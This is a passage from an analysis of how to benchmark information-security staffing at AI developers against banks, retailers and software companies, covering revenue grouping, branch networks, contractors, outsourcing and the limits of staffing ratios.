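**Company size.** Some security work takes about the same number of people however big the company is. Keeping one analyst on duty at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time employees working 40 hours each, before holidays and sick leave. That is 4.2% of a company with 100 employees and less than 0.01% of a company with 50,000. A small developer could therefore have a larger share of its staff in security than a large bank and still be less well defended.

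Benchmarks account for company size, usually by grouping companies by revenue. IANS's *The Evolution of Security Organization Design* (2025), which uses answers from about 1,500 CISOs and security staff, reports that companies with revenue between $50 million and $1 billion typically have three to 15 security employees. BetaNews' *The rise of the million dollar CISO* reports that CISOs at companies with more than $20 billion in revenue often manage teams of over 200. In RH-ISAC's figures for retail and hospitality companies, 58% of those with revenue below $2 billion had no more than five security staff, while 78% of those above $25 billion had at least 100.

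Grouping companies by revenue works badly for AI developers. Anthropic has roughly 5,300 employees and revenue of about $6.6 million per employee. This implies total revenue of about $35 billion, which puts it in the top group with some of the largest retailers. A security team of 200 would be 3.8% of Anthropic's staff, but only 0.2% of the staff of a retailer with 100,000 employees. Grouping by number of employees would instead put Anthropic with much smaller companies, whose security teams would be a far less demanding standard.

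**Branch networks.** If a bank has 50,000 employees, with 500 in security and 30,000 in branches, closing every branch would raise security's share of staff from 1% to 2.5% without any new hires. Branches do give the security team more to protect, since each has its own computers and cash machines. But a bank usually sets up its branches similarly, so the hundredth adds much less work than the first. An AI developer has few offices and no tellers. That alone will make security's share of its staff look high compared with almost any bank's.

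Employee headcounts leave out work done by outside providers, which companies rely on to different degrees. Outsourcing made up 12% of the average security budget in the IANS survey for 2025. RH-ISAC found that it made up 17% at companies with less than $2 billion in revenue and 9% at those with more than $25 billion. Headcounts therefore probably understate the security work done for small companies more than for large ones.

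Counting contractors corrects for only some of this. In the same survey, about 41% of CISOs had no contractors on their teams, but for 19%, contractors made up more than 30% of the team, so leaving them out would make those teams look much smaller than they are. The staff of a provider that sells monitoring as a service to 50 clients may not be counted as contractors at all.

A bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment and can insure against some losses, but an AI developer can't recall a stolen copy of its model weights. Banks face state attackers too, but much of their security work concerns criminals who want money and will move to an easier target. A government that wants a particular model can't switch to an easier target. On this argument, an AI developer needs a higher share of security staff than a bank to be equally safe.

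Model weights could be cheaper to defend, per dollar of value, than bank accounts. A bank has to protect millions of accounts that customers use every day, whereas a developer's most valuable models might fit in a few tightly controlled systems that hardly anyone needs to enter. In practice, researchers and products use the weights constantly, which weakens this argument. Still, it isn't clear how many extra security staff the difference in value should require, and no benchmark measures this.

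### Using benchmarks anyway

Benchmarks still have some use in judging AI developers. Philippou and colleagues use ratios because they make it possible to compare organisations of different sizes, and even a poor comparison can identify an extreme case. If a developer with 5,000 employees and billions in revenue had ten information security staff, no adjustment for branches, contractors or IT departments would make that look normal. A figure from outside the industry could also show that AI developers are all understaffed, which comparing them only with one another would not.

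According to IANS, CISOs refer to these benchmark ratios when they discuss the size of their programmes with finance chiefs and boards. A security chief at an AI developer who wants 50 more engineers may make a more persuasive case by showing that companies with similar revenue have twice as many security staff than by describing what a foreign intelligence service might do.

Matching a benchmark doesn't mean a developer has enough security staff, however. Only 11% of the CISOs in the 2025 IANS survey considered their organisations adequately staffed, while 53% called their teams somewhat or significantly understaffed. Even at companies with 100 or more security staff, more CISOs reported being stretched or short of people than having enough. A developer with an average share of security staff is therefore on par with companies whose CISOs mostly report needing more people, and most of those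 companies don't hold anything that a major government badly wants to copy.

The staffing levels used for comparison may also change. Hinton reports that, in the 2026 edition, 69% of CISOs expected AI to leave their need for existing staff unchanged, but 53% expected it to reduce their need for additional staff. If they are right, security teams will grow more slowly than they otherwise would, and a falling staffing ratio will be a weaker indicator of protection than it used to be. Budget ratios have a similar weakness, since 38% of organisations pay for AI out of IT, data or innovation budgets rather than the security budget.

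The narrowest fair comparison is of information security FTEs on a stated date, with outside staff listed separately and the denominator specified. That rules out company-wide totals such as Microsoft's 34,000 engineer equivalents. The other company should also resemble the AI developer. A cloud software company with a similar number of employees is a better match than a bank because, like an AI developer, it has no branches and most of its engineers build the product.

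Suppose A's 200 information security staff all work full-time and it also uses 20 full-time contractors, while a software company of the same size has 150 employees and 50 contractors doing the same kind of work. A has a third more FTE than the software company when only employees are counted (200 against 150), but 10% more when contractors are included (220 against 200).
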